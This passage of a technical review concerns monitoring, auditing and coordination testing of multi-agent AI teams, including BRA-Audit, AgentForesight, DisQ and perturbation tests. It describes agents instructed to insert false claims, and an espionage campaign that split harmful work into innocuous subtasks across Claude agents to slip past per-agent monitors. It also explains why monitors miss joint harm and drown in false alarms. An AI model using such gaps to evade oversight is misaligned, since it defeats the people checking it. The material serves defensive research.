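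| Writer | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Editor | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 0 |

The scheduler assigns the first audit to the analyst because the auditor can then check two agents' work while two more agents can still benefit. In the last round, the scheduler also always assigns one audit to the agent that produces the final answer. If the auditor finds a problem, the system blocks the affected work, rolls it back, and repeats only that part.

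In the experiments, a fifth of the agents were instructed to insert false claims or corrupted results. On a set of coordination puzzles, this cut the average score from 0.816 to 0.441, and *BRA-Audit* brought it back to 0.821. A method that inspects every interaction scored slightly higher (0.836) but used 65,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, compared with 54,500 for *BRA-Audit*. The same puzzles took 26,700 tokens per task without an attack or auditing, roughly half of what *BRA-Audit* used.

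On a set of logic problems, accuracy fell from 92% to 39% under attack. It recovered to 86% when the system chose which 40% of the possible points to audit, and to 82% when the same number of audits were placed at random. Most of the benefit therefore came from auditing at all, and choosing the points carefully added a little more. Careful placement mattered more on open-ended research tasks, where it scored 0.902, compared with 0.821 for random placement.

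More auditing also caused more false alarms. On problems with no attacker, auditing everything wrongly flagged 12% of the logic problems and 16% of the research tasks. A 40% budget wrongly flagged about 5% and 6%, and a 20% budget flagged none. But the 20% budget also recovered less accuracy, reaching only 76% on the attacked logic problems.

### AgentForesight: when to raise the alarm

*AgentForesight*, from May 2026, checks every step but uses a small model to limit the compute required. It aims to detect the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. Each alarm identifies the faulty step and the responsible agent.

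The researchers collected about 2,300 runs on maths, programming and general assistant tasks. Some failures occurred naturally. The researchers created others by inserting an error into a successful run and letting the team continue from there. They kept these altered runs only if the team then failed, because an error is not decisive if the team recovers from it.

The model was trained in two stages. First, it saw pairs of almost identical traces, one ending just before the decisive error and one just after, and learned to answer "continue" to the first and "alarm" to the second. Then reinforcement learning rewarded it for naming the right agent and a step close to the one where the error occurred.

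On runs held back from training, *AgentForesight* scored 66.4 out of 100 for finding the exact step, compared with 46.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the general-purpose models tested. When *AgentForesight* raised an alarm on a failed run, it was off by 0.59 steps on average, compared with 1.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The largest difference was in false alarms, with *AgentForesight* interrupting 2.4% of the good runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 43.2%. Newer general models may do better, but the comparison shows that a small model trained for the task can beat much larger ones that weren't.

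The model's exact-step score was 77.4 for maths but 48.7 for general assistant tasks, where it is harder to tell when a run went wrong. On a separate benchmark with agent teams it hadn't trained on, it identified the right step 57.7% of the time and was off by 1.62 steps on average.

### Harm that no single agent shows

If the monitor on each drone sees only that drone's actions, both monitors let their drone enter the corridor, because entering is normally allowed, and A and B collide. The example from Adalat and colleagues shows that stricter monitors don't solve this, because no set of separate permissions allows exactly the three safe combinations (only A enters, only B enters, or neither does). Separate permissions can let both drones enter, which is unsafe, or let neither enter, which is useless. They can also let one enter and make the other wait, but then somebody has to coordinate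 the two monitors in advance.

The same gap let through the espionage campaign in which attackers split the work into harmless-looking subtasks for several Claude agents. *BRA-Audit* narrows the gap because its auditor reads a whole region of the graph and can compare the work of several agents. But it can only combine work that the graph connects. For example, two purchasing agents might each be allowed to spend up to €10,000 and never exchange messages. If both buy the same part on the same day, each purchase is within the rules, and no path in the graph connects the two. A monitor on the shared budget would catch the double purchase, but only if someone had anticipated the problem and added one.

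### Alarms that come too late

*AgentForesight* evaluates a turn after an agent has produced it, together with its result. An alarm at step 12 can therefore stop step 13, but not step 12. This is early enough if step 12 is a bad plan, but too late if it sends a customer an email or deletes a database. Even a perfect detector of this kind can't prevent harm done in a single step. If the alarm comes a step or two late, the error has more time to spread.

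Tuan and Sanyal make a broader version of this objection, that monitoring after deployment intervenes only once harm has occurred. This is true of monitors that check results, but not of a mediator that checks an action before allowing it. Tuan and Sanyal also object to requiring human approval for actions, because it creates bottlenecks and the reviewers may not know the field. In the tunnel, a person could easily decide which of two waiting drones goes first, but could not step in when two drones are half a second from a collision.

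Sometimes the system receives the information in time but can't interpret it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the last seconds before an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The software then reclassified her repeatedly, from "other" to "vehicle" to "bicycle" to "unknown", and back to "bicycle" 1.2 seconds before impact. As a result, it never predicted her path correctly.

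Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a safety check is useless if it relies on an inaccurate model of the world. The braking formula for the drones has the same weakness. If dust on A's camera makes B look five metres away when it is two, the decision module will calculate correctly but switch too late. A second, simpler sensor would help, but simple guards tend to react crudely, for instance by braking hard for a cardboard box.

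### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 step in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million steps then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. In general, the number of false alarms per true alarm is

(1 − *p*) *f* / (*p* *c*) = (0.9999 × 0.01) / (0.0001 × 0.95) ≈ 105,

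where *p* is the share of steps that are harmful, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *c* is the share of harmful steps that the monitor catches. A person who investigates every alarm will find a real problem less than 1% of the time, and will probably start to click them away.

Catching more of the harmful steps hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all of them would still raise 100 false alarms for each true one. To get one false alarm per true one, the designer has to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

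A second check on every flagged step can reduce false alarms, but how much depends on whether the two checks make mistakes independently. If they did, and had the same error rates, about 100 false alarms and 90 true alarms would be left per million steps. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can feasibly verify such independence, because some situations are hard for every system. Two language models that share training data are especially likely to misread the same step.

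Test results must be converted before they can be used in this calculation. The 2.4% false-alarm rate of *AgentForesight* is per run, which is much better than 2.4% per step. A monitor that wrongly flagged even 1% of steps would interrupt about 18% of good twenty-step runs. Failed runs are also far more common in a test set than they should be in service. If 1 run in 1,000 contained a decisive error, *AgentForesight* would interrupt about 24 good runs per 1,000 and raise an alarm at the right step in a bad run about 0.6 times, or roughly 40 false alarms for each correctly placed one. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the ratio would be about 800 to 1.

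Alarms can still be useful despite these figures. Operators may tolerate a hundred false alarms if each one only triggers a quick automatic check or a two-second pause, but they will soon turn the monitor off if each one stops a factory or wakes an engineer.

### Hard limits on actions

The base-rate problem arises only when a monitor has to guess whether a step is harmful. A hard limit avoids the problem because it rules out an action whatever the agent's reasons for it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can check its position and turn it back at the boundary. Neither system uses AI, so engineers can verify both by conventional methods, even if the AI pilot is unpredictable.

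For software agents, the equivalent is a list of permissions. In Paduraru and colleagues' framework, an agent may take an action only if its list covers everything the action requires. Tuan and Sanyal describe a compliance agent that may flag suspicious transactions and file reports, but may not approve loans or execute trades. If software outside the model enforces these limits, the agent can't approve a loan even if somebody tricks it into trying. Such limits are the most convincing part of Ng and colleagues' case for building safety into the harness.

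Limiting A and B with separate permission lists has the same problem as giving them separate shields, because the danger comes from both drones using the corridor at the same time. The limit can instead apply to the corridor, with a single electronic token that a drone must hold while inside. Only one drone can hold it at once, so no software has to predict what either drone will do.

Hard limits also often fail to separate harmful actions from harmless ones. A ban on deleting files prevents routine cleanup as well as disasters, and many harmful actions, such as sending a customer wrong advice, are of the same kind as harmless ones. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a second system steps in when the plant approaches its limits, and a simple, thoroughly verified shutdown system acts if both fail.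 The second layer handles most problems, so the crude shutdown system rarely has to act.

The token prevents collisions but doesn't keep the drones moving. If drone C breaks down in the corridor while holding it, the other three will wait outside indefinitely without breaking any rule. A time limit on the token would let the next drone in, and it would hit C. The designers need a way to confirm that the corridor is empty before they release the token, and they are more likely to discover this problem by switching off a drone on a test bench than by reading the rule.

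## Measuring whether agents coordinate

Suppose the four drones inspect every section of wall in a mock tunnel without a collision. The team gets a full score, but drone A may have done all the inspecting while the other three hovered at the entrance. The mock tunnel may also have been short enough for one drone to finish alone. In both cases, the run is poor evidence of what will happen when two drones need the corridor at once.

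Auditors who rely on the score alone are following common research practice. According to *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), researchers judge teams of language models almost entirely by what the teams produce.

### Why a high score can hide poor teamwork

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players fetch onions, cook soup and serve it for a shared reward. They counted constructive interdependencies, where one player's action enables a later action by the other and helps to finish a soup. For example, one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up and cooks it. Passing the same onion back and forth doesn't count.

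In a kitchen where either player could make soup alone, two training methods called COLE and HSP each produced a pair of agents that scored 120. The COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pair 1.82. In a second kitchen, a counter separated the players, so they had to hand over ingredients to make soup. When the agents played with humans, the correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in the divided kitchen and 0.19 in the first.

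The human players often tried to start a hand-over. The agents ignored 70% to 98% of these attempts in the open kitchen, depending on how they had been trained, and 37% to 41% in the divided kitchen. A helpful human can make up for a partner that ignores hand-overs, in which case the team's score doesn't show the problem.

An auditor therefore needs to know whether a test scenario requires cooperation. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) shows how to prove this for a grid world in which robots must reach exits past coloured lasers. A laser destroys any robot of a different colour, but a robot of the same colour can block the beam and let the others pass. The method translates the rules into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the team can win within a fixed number of steps without any robot helping another. If the team can win, but only with help, the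 layout requires cooperation.

On new layouts that the robots could solve without help, up to 81% of the robots reached an exit, and the whole team succeeded in up to 79% of runs. On layouts that required help, 29% of the robots reached an exit, but the whole team succeeded in at most 0.4% of runs. A score that gives credit for each robot would make these teams look mediocre at cooperation, though they had hardly learned it. Molinghen and colleagues also point to earlier work on the video game StarCraft, where a policy given only the clock, with no information about allies or enemies, still wins some battles that researchers use to test teamwork.

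For the drones, an auditor could choose a tunnel with more wall than one drone can cover on one battery. Several drones would then have to work, but they might not meet in the corridor, so their starting positions matter too.

Teams of language models can also leave the work to one member. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined a trained pair in which one agent plans and the other reasons through the steps. The reasoning agent often gave blank responses, which left the work to the planner and led to wrong answers.

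*AgentWorld* (2026) measures coordination by tracing a success back through every earlier action it depended on. If *T* is the set of all actions in the run and *C* is the set that contributed to the success, the team's effectiveness is |*C*| / |*T*|. If four drones take equally many actions, and all of drone A's contribute but none of the others' do, the result is 1/4. It is also 1/4 if every drone wastes three quarters of its actions. Calculating the ratio for each drone separately distinguishes the two cases, giving 1, 0, 0 and 0 in the first and 1/4 for each drone in the second.

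### Process measures: conflicts and idle time

A process measure counts events in the trace that show how agents work together, such as two agents choosing the same task. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) presents a simulator called STAT, built for this purpose. Its agents choose tasks on a map, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task, the closest one keeps it and the others lose a turn.

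At each moment *t* when agents have to choose, let *n*ₜ(*j*) be the number that pick task *j*. A conflict is a task that more than one agent picks, and forced idling is the number of agents that lose their turn:

*K*ₜ = number of tasks with *n*ₜ(*j*) > 1

*F*ₜ = sum of (*n*ₜ(*j*) − 1) over those tasks.

The two can move in opposite directions, as the drones show when they choose which wall section to inspect next.

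| Choices | Conflicts | Forced idling | Sections started |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four choose section 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A and B choose 7, C and D choose 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each chooses a different section | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All four hover | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compare runs of different lengths, Cardei and colleagues divided these counts by the number of moments when agents had a choice. They then compared 276 pairs of teams. The two teams in each pair faced the same setting but were trained by different methods. In 121 pairs, the teams' average returns (the total reward per run) differed by at most 1%. In 38 of these pairs, one team had at least twice as much forced idling as the other, and in 31, one team had at least twice as many conflicts.

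One possible explanation is that the reward did not penalize conflicts. The researchers therefore retrained teams with a penalty for every agent that lost its turn. Conflicts fell by 22.4% under one training method, 11.7% under another and 3.8% under a third, while the original task return changed by less than 0.4% in each case. The score doesn't reflect these conflicts, but the result also suggests that conflicts do little harm in STAT, where agents can't collide and the loser wastes a single step. Two drones that choose the same slot in the corridor could crash. The auditor has to decide which conflicts matter for safety, because the number of conflicts alone doesn't show how harmful they are.

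The last row of the table shows the main way a low conflict count can mislead. Four drones hovering in deadlock have no conflicts, and neither do four drones that divide the work well. STAT rules this out by forbidding agents to idle while tasks remain, but many environments allow idling. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, a team trained with the method MAPPO had only 0.16% of its forward moves blocked. A team trained with IPPO, a related method, had 2.27% blocked, about 14 times the rate. Yet the MAPPO team averaged 0.12 deliveries per run and the IPPO team 2.71. The MAPPO robots rarely got in each other's way because they did so little work.

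Cardei and colleagues therefore interpret measures of interference alongside measures of completed work, wasted time, and how evenly agents share the work. Together, these measures can also help explain a bad score. In STAT, a larger map reduced the return mainly because agents spent longer travelling, without many more conflicts. Adding agents generally increased the pressure from conflicts. Faster drones might fix the first problem, but they won't stop two drones from choosing the same section.

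Similar counts exist for teams of language models. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) records how many messages a team sends per completed task, how often an agent truthfully answers a request, and how often it finishes a task once it has everything it needs. The last measure helps separate agents that can't do the work from agents that don't get help. The number of messages is harder to interpret, since a low count can mean the team is efficient or that its members share too little.

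*CoCoBench* (2026), a test for teams of simulated robots controlled by language models, also scores coordination separately from task success. Performance on one type of coordination did not necessarily carry over to another. Coordination was harder in larger teams, although strong models such as GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held up better than weaker open models.

Process measures are worth repeating after a team is retrained, because *MEAL* (2025) found that cooperation can weaken as agents learn new tasks even while their score holds steady. But the measures have to be chosen for each environment, and that choice is partly a matter of judgement. Most of the comparisons in *Coordination Matters* are observational, so showing that a conflict caused a delay would require intervening on the test bench.

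### The Q-value gap: finding risky starts before a run

Process measures need a completed run. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes a measure that a tester can calculate before the agents move. It applies to agents trained by Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates a Q-value for each possible action: the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. An agent's highest Q-value is therefore its estimate of how well the run will go.

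Agents that share a reward should make similar estimates of their return. In the researchers' example, one agent expects a return of 100 and another expects 20 from the same starting state. Both will receive the same return, so at least one estimate will be wrong by 40 or more. This disagreement suggests that the agents may not have learned to work together in this situation.

For a whole team, the measure adds up the disagreements between all pairs of agents:

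*D*(*s*) = Σ |max *Q*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *a*) − max *Q*ⱼ(*o*ⱼ, *a*)|, over all pairs *i* < *j*.

Here *s* is the starting state, *o*ᵢ is what agent *i* observes, and each maximum is over that agent's possible actions *a*. In the example, *D* is 80. If a third agent also expected 100, *D* would be 0 + 80 + 80 = 160. A Q-value gap exists when *D*(*s*) exceeds a threshold λ.

The right threshold depends on the team and on the scale of its rewards. Gross and colleagues calibrate it by running 25 test episodes, recording *D* at the start of each, and setting the threshold λ at the 90th percentile, so that about one starting state in ten should exceed it. With only 25 samples, the actual share typically fell between 4% and 25%. Using 250 samples narrowed the range to between 7% and 14%, but every calibration run uses up part of the test budget.

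Their selection method, DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"), filters starting states proposed by another program, which might, for example, place the agents at random. DisQ puts each agent's observation through its network once and calculates *D*. If *D* is above λ, the tester runs the scenario. If not, the scenario is discarded without being simulated, and the program proposes another.

The researchers tested DisQ in four simulated environments. In Speaker Listener, one agent can only talk and has to guide another to the right landmark. In Simple Spread, agents try to cover all the landmarks without colliding. In Coin Collector, agents gather coins, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. A run counted as a failure if its reward was among roughly the worst 5% found by random testing. The researchers also tried DisQ with a genetic algorithm,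 which repeatedly combines and alters the starting states that led to the lowest rewards. The table gives the share of executed runs that failed with two agents in each environment, each with its own network.

| Environment | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
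| Coin Collector | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

In Speaker Listener, the genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs. Without DisQ, it found 2,691 failures but needed 25,000 runs. DisQ is therefore most useful when only a limited number of runs is practical, as would be the case with real drones. If it is practical to simulate every run, doing so finds more failures.

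DisQ can also make testing worse. With three agents in Simple Spread that all used the same network, the rate at which the genetic algorithm found failures dropped from 20.7% to 5.9% when DisQ filtered its scenarios. Random testing with DisQ found failures in 3.4% of runs, a lower rate than random testing alone achieved.

DisQ requires each agent to have its own estimates (Q-values) of the shared reward its actions will bring, which rules out many other training methods. MAPPO, for example, normally trains one value network for all agents, so there are no separate estimates to compare. Agents built from prompted language models don't have such estimates either. The tester also needs white-box access to the Q-values, which developers normally have for their own agents but not for a supplier's.

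The third assumption is that the starting state affects how the run turns out. In Knight Wizard Zombies, the agents' starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward, compared with 7% in two-agent Simple Spread, so the starting state gave DisQ almost no information about the outcome. Even in Simple Spread, many failures began without a gap. When each agent had its own network, 22% of failures began with a gap, 60% developed one only later, and 18% never had one. When the agents shared a network, 74% never had one.

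Agents can agree on the return they expect and still fail to coordinate. Suppose drones A and B run the same network and approach the corridor from opposite ends, so their views are mirror images. If the network treats the two views alike, both drones will expect the same return, and *D* will be zero just before they deadlock. In one failure that Gross and colleagues examined closely, the two agents' estimates differed by 4.5, above the threshold of 3.79. But both agents expected a return of about −40 and the result was −83, so their shared error was far larger than their disagreement.

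Disagreement can also be harmless, since agents may see different parts of the situation. It means little until training has produced good estimates. For some partly trained teams, random testing with DisQ selected fewer failures than random testing alone.

A low reward doesn't prove that poor coordination caused it. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, agents collided in 48% of failed runs but also in 22% of the others. Gross and colleagues therefore claim only that DisQ finds low-reward runs, some of which may be due to one agent acting badly. A tester still has to read the trace to find out what went wrong.

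### Redundancy and synergy

Information decomposition tests whether agents carry the same information about an outcome or information that is useful only in combination. It needs only records of behaviour, so it also works for language models whose internals the tester cannot inspect. The basic quantity is mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures in bits how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*.

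The corridor is a simple example. Let *X*₁ be 1 if drone A advances and 0 if it waits, and let *X*₂ be the same for drone B. Let *Y* be 1 if a drone gets through safely. This happens only when exactly one drone advances, so *Y* is the exclusive-or of *X*₁ and *X*₂.

| *X*₁ (A) | *X*₂ (B) | *Y* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Deadlock |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | B gets through |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A gets through |
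| 1 | 1 | 0 | Collision |

Suppose each drone decides by tossing a fair coin. Someone who watches only A or only B learns nothing about the result, because the chance of success is 50% whatever that drone does. Someone who watches both knows the result for certain, which is one bit of information. That bit is synergy, information that the two sources provide only together.

Redundancy is information that each source provides on its own. If A and B photograph the same wall section and each correctly reports whether it has a crack, the second report adds nothing.

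Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, write the full breakdown for two sources as

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy,

where the unique terms are what only one source provides. Data give the information in each source alone and in both together, which is three numbers for four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition for one of the terms. A common choice is to set redundancy equal to the smaller of *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) and *I*(*X*₂; *Y*). For the coin-tossing drones, this gives zero redundancy, zero unique information and one bit of synergy.

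Those drones also fail half the time, so synergy is not the same as good coordination. If they took turns perfectly, *Y* would always be 1, leaving no uncertainty to reduce, and every term, including synergy, would be zero. An auditor therefore can't just set a minimum level of synergy as a pass criterion.

### Riedl's guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether synergy and redundancy are related to success. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their sum had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

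Halving the remaining range each time, the obvious strategy, fails if every agent uses it. If ten agents all guess 25, the total is 250, and if they all guess 12, it is 120. As long as their guesses are identical, the total is a multiple of ten and cannot be 137. Some agents have to adjust more than others, but nobody can tell them which ones.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, a job and a personality. The third prompt added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and to complement them. Psychologists call this reasoning about other minds "theory of mind."

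To measure synergy, Riedl calculated how well each pair of agents' current guesses together predicted both of their next guesses, beyond what either guess could predict alone. He compared the results with shuffled data because small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance. He found evidence of synergy under all three prompts, though on this pairwise test it was only borderline for the theory-of-mind groups.

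The prompts changed how the groups behaved. Agents with personas settled into more distinct roles, for instance by consistently guessing high or low, and the theory-of-mind prompt strengthened this effect. Three agents' guesses reliably helped predict the whole group's next error only in the theory-of-mind groups. But success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, so a tester who looked only at the score would have missed the change in behavior.

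Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the combination did. In simplified form, the statistical model was

log-odds of success = *b*₀ + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*R* + 0.24 *S* × *R* + controls,

where *S* is synergy and *R* is redundancy. The positive product term (*p* = 0.014) means that extra synergy helps more when redundancy is high, and the reverse. This fits the game, in which the agents need to pursue the same total while making different adjustments. A group with only the shared aim overshoots together, and a group with only the differences has no common direction.

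Riedl calculated both quantities from the first ten rounds, because groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns. About 23% of groups had finished by then, so he used statistical weights to correct for their absence. The finding is plausible but rests on one game and a moderately strong statistical result. Tests with four other models also showed signs of synergy, although groups of the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, solved the game at most 14% of the time.

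The estimates also depend on technical choices. The main analysis sorted guesses into two categories, high and low. When Riedl used three categories and removed steady trends over time, the pairwise test found synergy in the plain and persona groups but not in the theory-of-mind groups. When he instead removed the behavior expected from simple agents that halve the range, it found synergy only in the theory-of-mind groups. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to define redundancy. An auditor should settle these choices before seeing the results, as with any pass criterion.

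A full decomposition is also impractical for six or more agents, because the number of terms grows too fast with team size. Riedl therefore worked with pairs and triples. Such a test can miss a pattern that exists only among four or more agents.

The trade-off that Riedl and Rosas describe between robustness and efficiency may be the most useful part of the theory for safety. Redundant information survives the loss of one source, but synergistic information may not. If two drones must combine photographs from different angles to work out a crack's depth, losing either drone means losing the measurement. If each drone can measure the depth alone, the team can lose one and still get the measurement, although a flaw in their shared vision model would affect both. A tester can tell which case applies by switching off one drone and repeating the run.

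## Perturbation tests: changing one message or agent at a time

In a perturbation test, the tester changes one message or agent, for example by switching off one drone, then repeats the run with everything else held fixed and measures the effect. This can show whether drone A braked because of B's message or B's lights, which a log couldn't. The result depends heavily on what the tester puts in place of the message or agent.

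### Replaying the same situation

The tester runs the team up to the moment of interest, saves its state, and continues from there many times, making the change in only some of the runs. The unchanged runs show how much the outcome varies without the change.

*Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) tests almost exactly the problem that drones A and B face. Two simulated robots start at opposite ends of a one-lane corridor and have to swap places. The researchers paused the simulation when each robot could either go or wait, and had each trained policy choose 1,000 times from there. With three existing methods, the robots exchanged messages and then each made its own random choice. Because they chose separately, all four combinations came up about equally often, and only about half of the joint actions were valid, as with the drones that tossed coins.

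In the researchers' own method, the robots send each other provisional choices and revise them over several rounds before they act. The share of valid joint actions was 94.8% with four rounds, 99.6% with eight and 99.9% with twelve. The trained networks and the situation stayed the same, so the extra rounds must have caused the improvement.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a team of language models can restart exactly from its trace. The replay is exact if the trace records everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. If something is truly random, the tester can redraw it on each replay, which adds noise but no systematic error. If something that matters is neither recorded nor redrawn, the replay is not guaranteed to be accurate. A simulated tunnel can meet these conditions,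 but a real one has air currents and dust that testers cannot restore to their earlier state.

Chen and colleagues also derive how much noise to expect. If a tester compares two versions of a message and continues each one *c* times, the difference between the average outcomes has variance

2σ² / *c*,

where σ² is the variance of the outcome from one continuation to the next. For a pass-or-fail outcome that passes half the time, σ² = 0.25. With four continuations of each version, the standard error is √(0.5/4) ≈ 0.35, or 35 percentage points, which is useless for judging a single message. Getting it down to 5 points takes 200 continuations of each. Most of the experiments below therefore use only a few continuations per situation and average over many situations.

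The formula doesn't include the number of agents, and the noise that Chen and colleagues measured in workflows with 2 to 10 steps was within 10% of its prediction. But the effect of changing a message can be smaller in a long chain. When the first agent's possible messages were ranked separately on two halves of the data, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The correlation was lower in the ten-agent chain because the first agent only restated the problem, and how it did so made little difference.

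### Sending information and using it

A receiver can ignore an informative message. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes the receiver's behaviour. If B radios "entering from the east" whenever it enters, B is signalling, but A is listening only if it would have acted differently without the message.

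Their experiment shows how easily a tester can mistake signalling for communication. Two agents played small games with new random payoffs each round, and could send each other a symbol before acting. The researchers measured signalling as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In games with two actions it was 0.202, compared with about 0.001 for random messages. A tester reading the logs would have concluded that the agents were announcing their moves.

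The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. The senders' real messages still matched their actions just as well (0.198), and the average reward hardly changed (1.42, compared with 1.43). Since no receiver ever got a real message, helping the receivers can't be why the match developed. It was a by-product of using one network to produce both the action and the message. When separate networks produced them, the measure of the match fell to 0.028.

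To test for listening, Lowe and colleagues kept the game fixed, changed the message and checked whether the receiver's choice changed. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, the message made practically no difference.

Correlations can also miss listening that does occur. Suppose A is outside the corridor in half the flights and inside it in the other half. Without a message, A advances if it is outside and stops to take photographs if it is inside. When it receives the message "entering from the east", it waits if it is outside and advances if it is inside. Over all flights, A advances half the time whether or not it receives the message, so the correlation is zero even though the message changed every decision. Comparing each flight with and without the message would show this.

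Deleting the message is a poor test, however, because a neural network that has always received one may fail when that input is blank, even if the messages never contained useful information. The tester would then see performance drop and wrongly conclude that the agents had been communicating. Replacing the message with a realistic one, such as a message from another run, avoids most of this problem.

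Listening to other agents isn't always good for the team either, because language models often follow bad advice, as the experiments below show. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives agents an extra reward for messages that change what another agent does, and argues that this is safe because the receiver can ignore a message with nothing valuable in it. That is plausible for agents that learn from experience whom to ignore, but less so for language models.

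### Four versions of one message

When language models exchange internal states instead of text, people can't read these latent messages, so perturbation is one of the few ways to find out what they do. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) intercepted each message just before it reached the agent that gives the final answer, and compared four versions:

- *No message.*
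- *A message from another example*: what the same sender produced for a different question in the same test, with roughly the same length.
- *A self-generated message*: what the receiver produces for the current question, using the same amount of computation.
- *The real message.*

For drone A at the corridor, the equivalents would be silence, a recording of B from another flight, A's guess about B based on its camera, and B's actual message.

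Let *U* be the share of questions that the team answers correctly. The measures needed to read the results are

overall effect = *U*(real) − *U*(none)

other-example effect = *U*(other) − *U*(none)

content gain = *U*(real) − *U*(other)

self-substitution gap = *U*(real) − *U*(self).

The overall effect is the sum of the other-example effect and the content gain. The content gain measures how much more a message helps when it is about the right question. The self-substitution gap measures how much more it helps when another agent wrote it. The audit also checks for signalling, by testing whether the message reveals if the sender's answer was right. It checks for listening by measuring how much the receiver's predicted next words change.

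On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, a team built from the small model Qwen3-4B gave this result in percentage points:

−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17.

The audit found two opposite effects, both too large to put down to chance. A message about another question lowered the team's accuracy by about six points, and having the right content instead raised it by about five. A plain accuracy test, which compares only the real message with no message, would have shown a difference of one point over 300 runs. A developer might then have decided that the channel did nothing, and either kept it as harmless or removed it as useless. The audit's results suggest keeping the message's content and finding out why the message disrupts the receiver.

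The loss of 6.17 points may occur because latent messages disrupt the receiver whatever they contain, or because the working for another question misleads it. If the second explanation is right, part of the 5.17-point gain comes only from the absence of misleading content. A message from a different test would help distinguish between these explanations, and the framework of Zhang and Emu includes such a comparison.

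Their figures also show how each version compares with no message. The middle column here follows from the self-substitution gaps they report.

| Test and model | Message from another example | Self-generated message | Real message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −6.17 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +8.33 | +8.33 | +15.00 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +8.13 | 0.00 | +10.00 |

On GSM8K, the receiver scored two points higher with its own message than with the sender's. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the second agent contributed anything. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the real message raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 points. A message about a different problem produced more than half of that gain, so that part can't have come from information about the problem at hand.

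Oddly, the larger model in the last row gained 8 points from another agent's message about the wrong problem but nothing from its own message about the right one. The test had only 40 questions, and the 95% interval for the ten-point gap between real and self-generated messages runs from 2.5 to 20 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

On GSM8K, both parts of the effect changed sign between the smaller and larger models. With the larger model, the other-example message contributed +3.96 points and the content −2.29, for an overall effect of +1.67, although this test used only 60 questions. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about a larger one from the same family.

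A tester also cannot judge from the receiver's reaction whether a message improved accuracy. In some runs, the message strongly changed the receiver's prediction of its first word without improving accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy improved even in runs where that prediction hardly changed.

### When advice makes the next agent less safe

The same method works when the outcome being measured is safety. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) studied teams in which two specialists and a coordinator prepare a recommendation and a fourth agent, the executor, acts on it. The software saves the first three agents' work, then gives the executor the real recommendation, nothing, or a neutral placebo in the same format.

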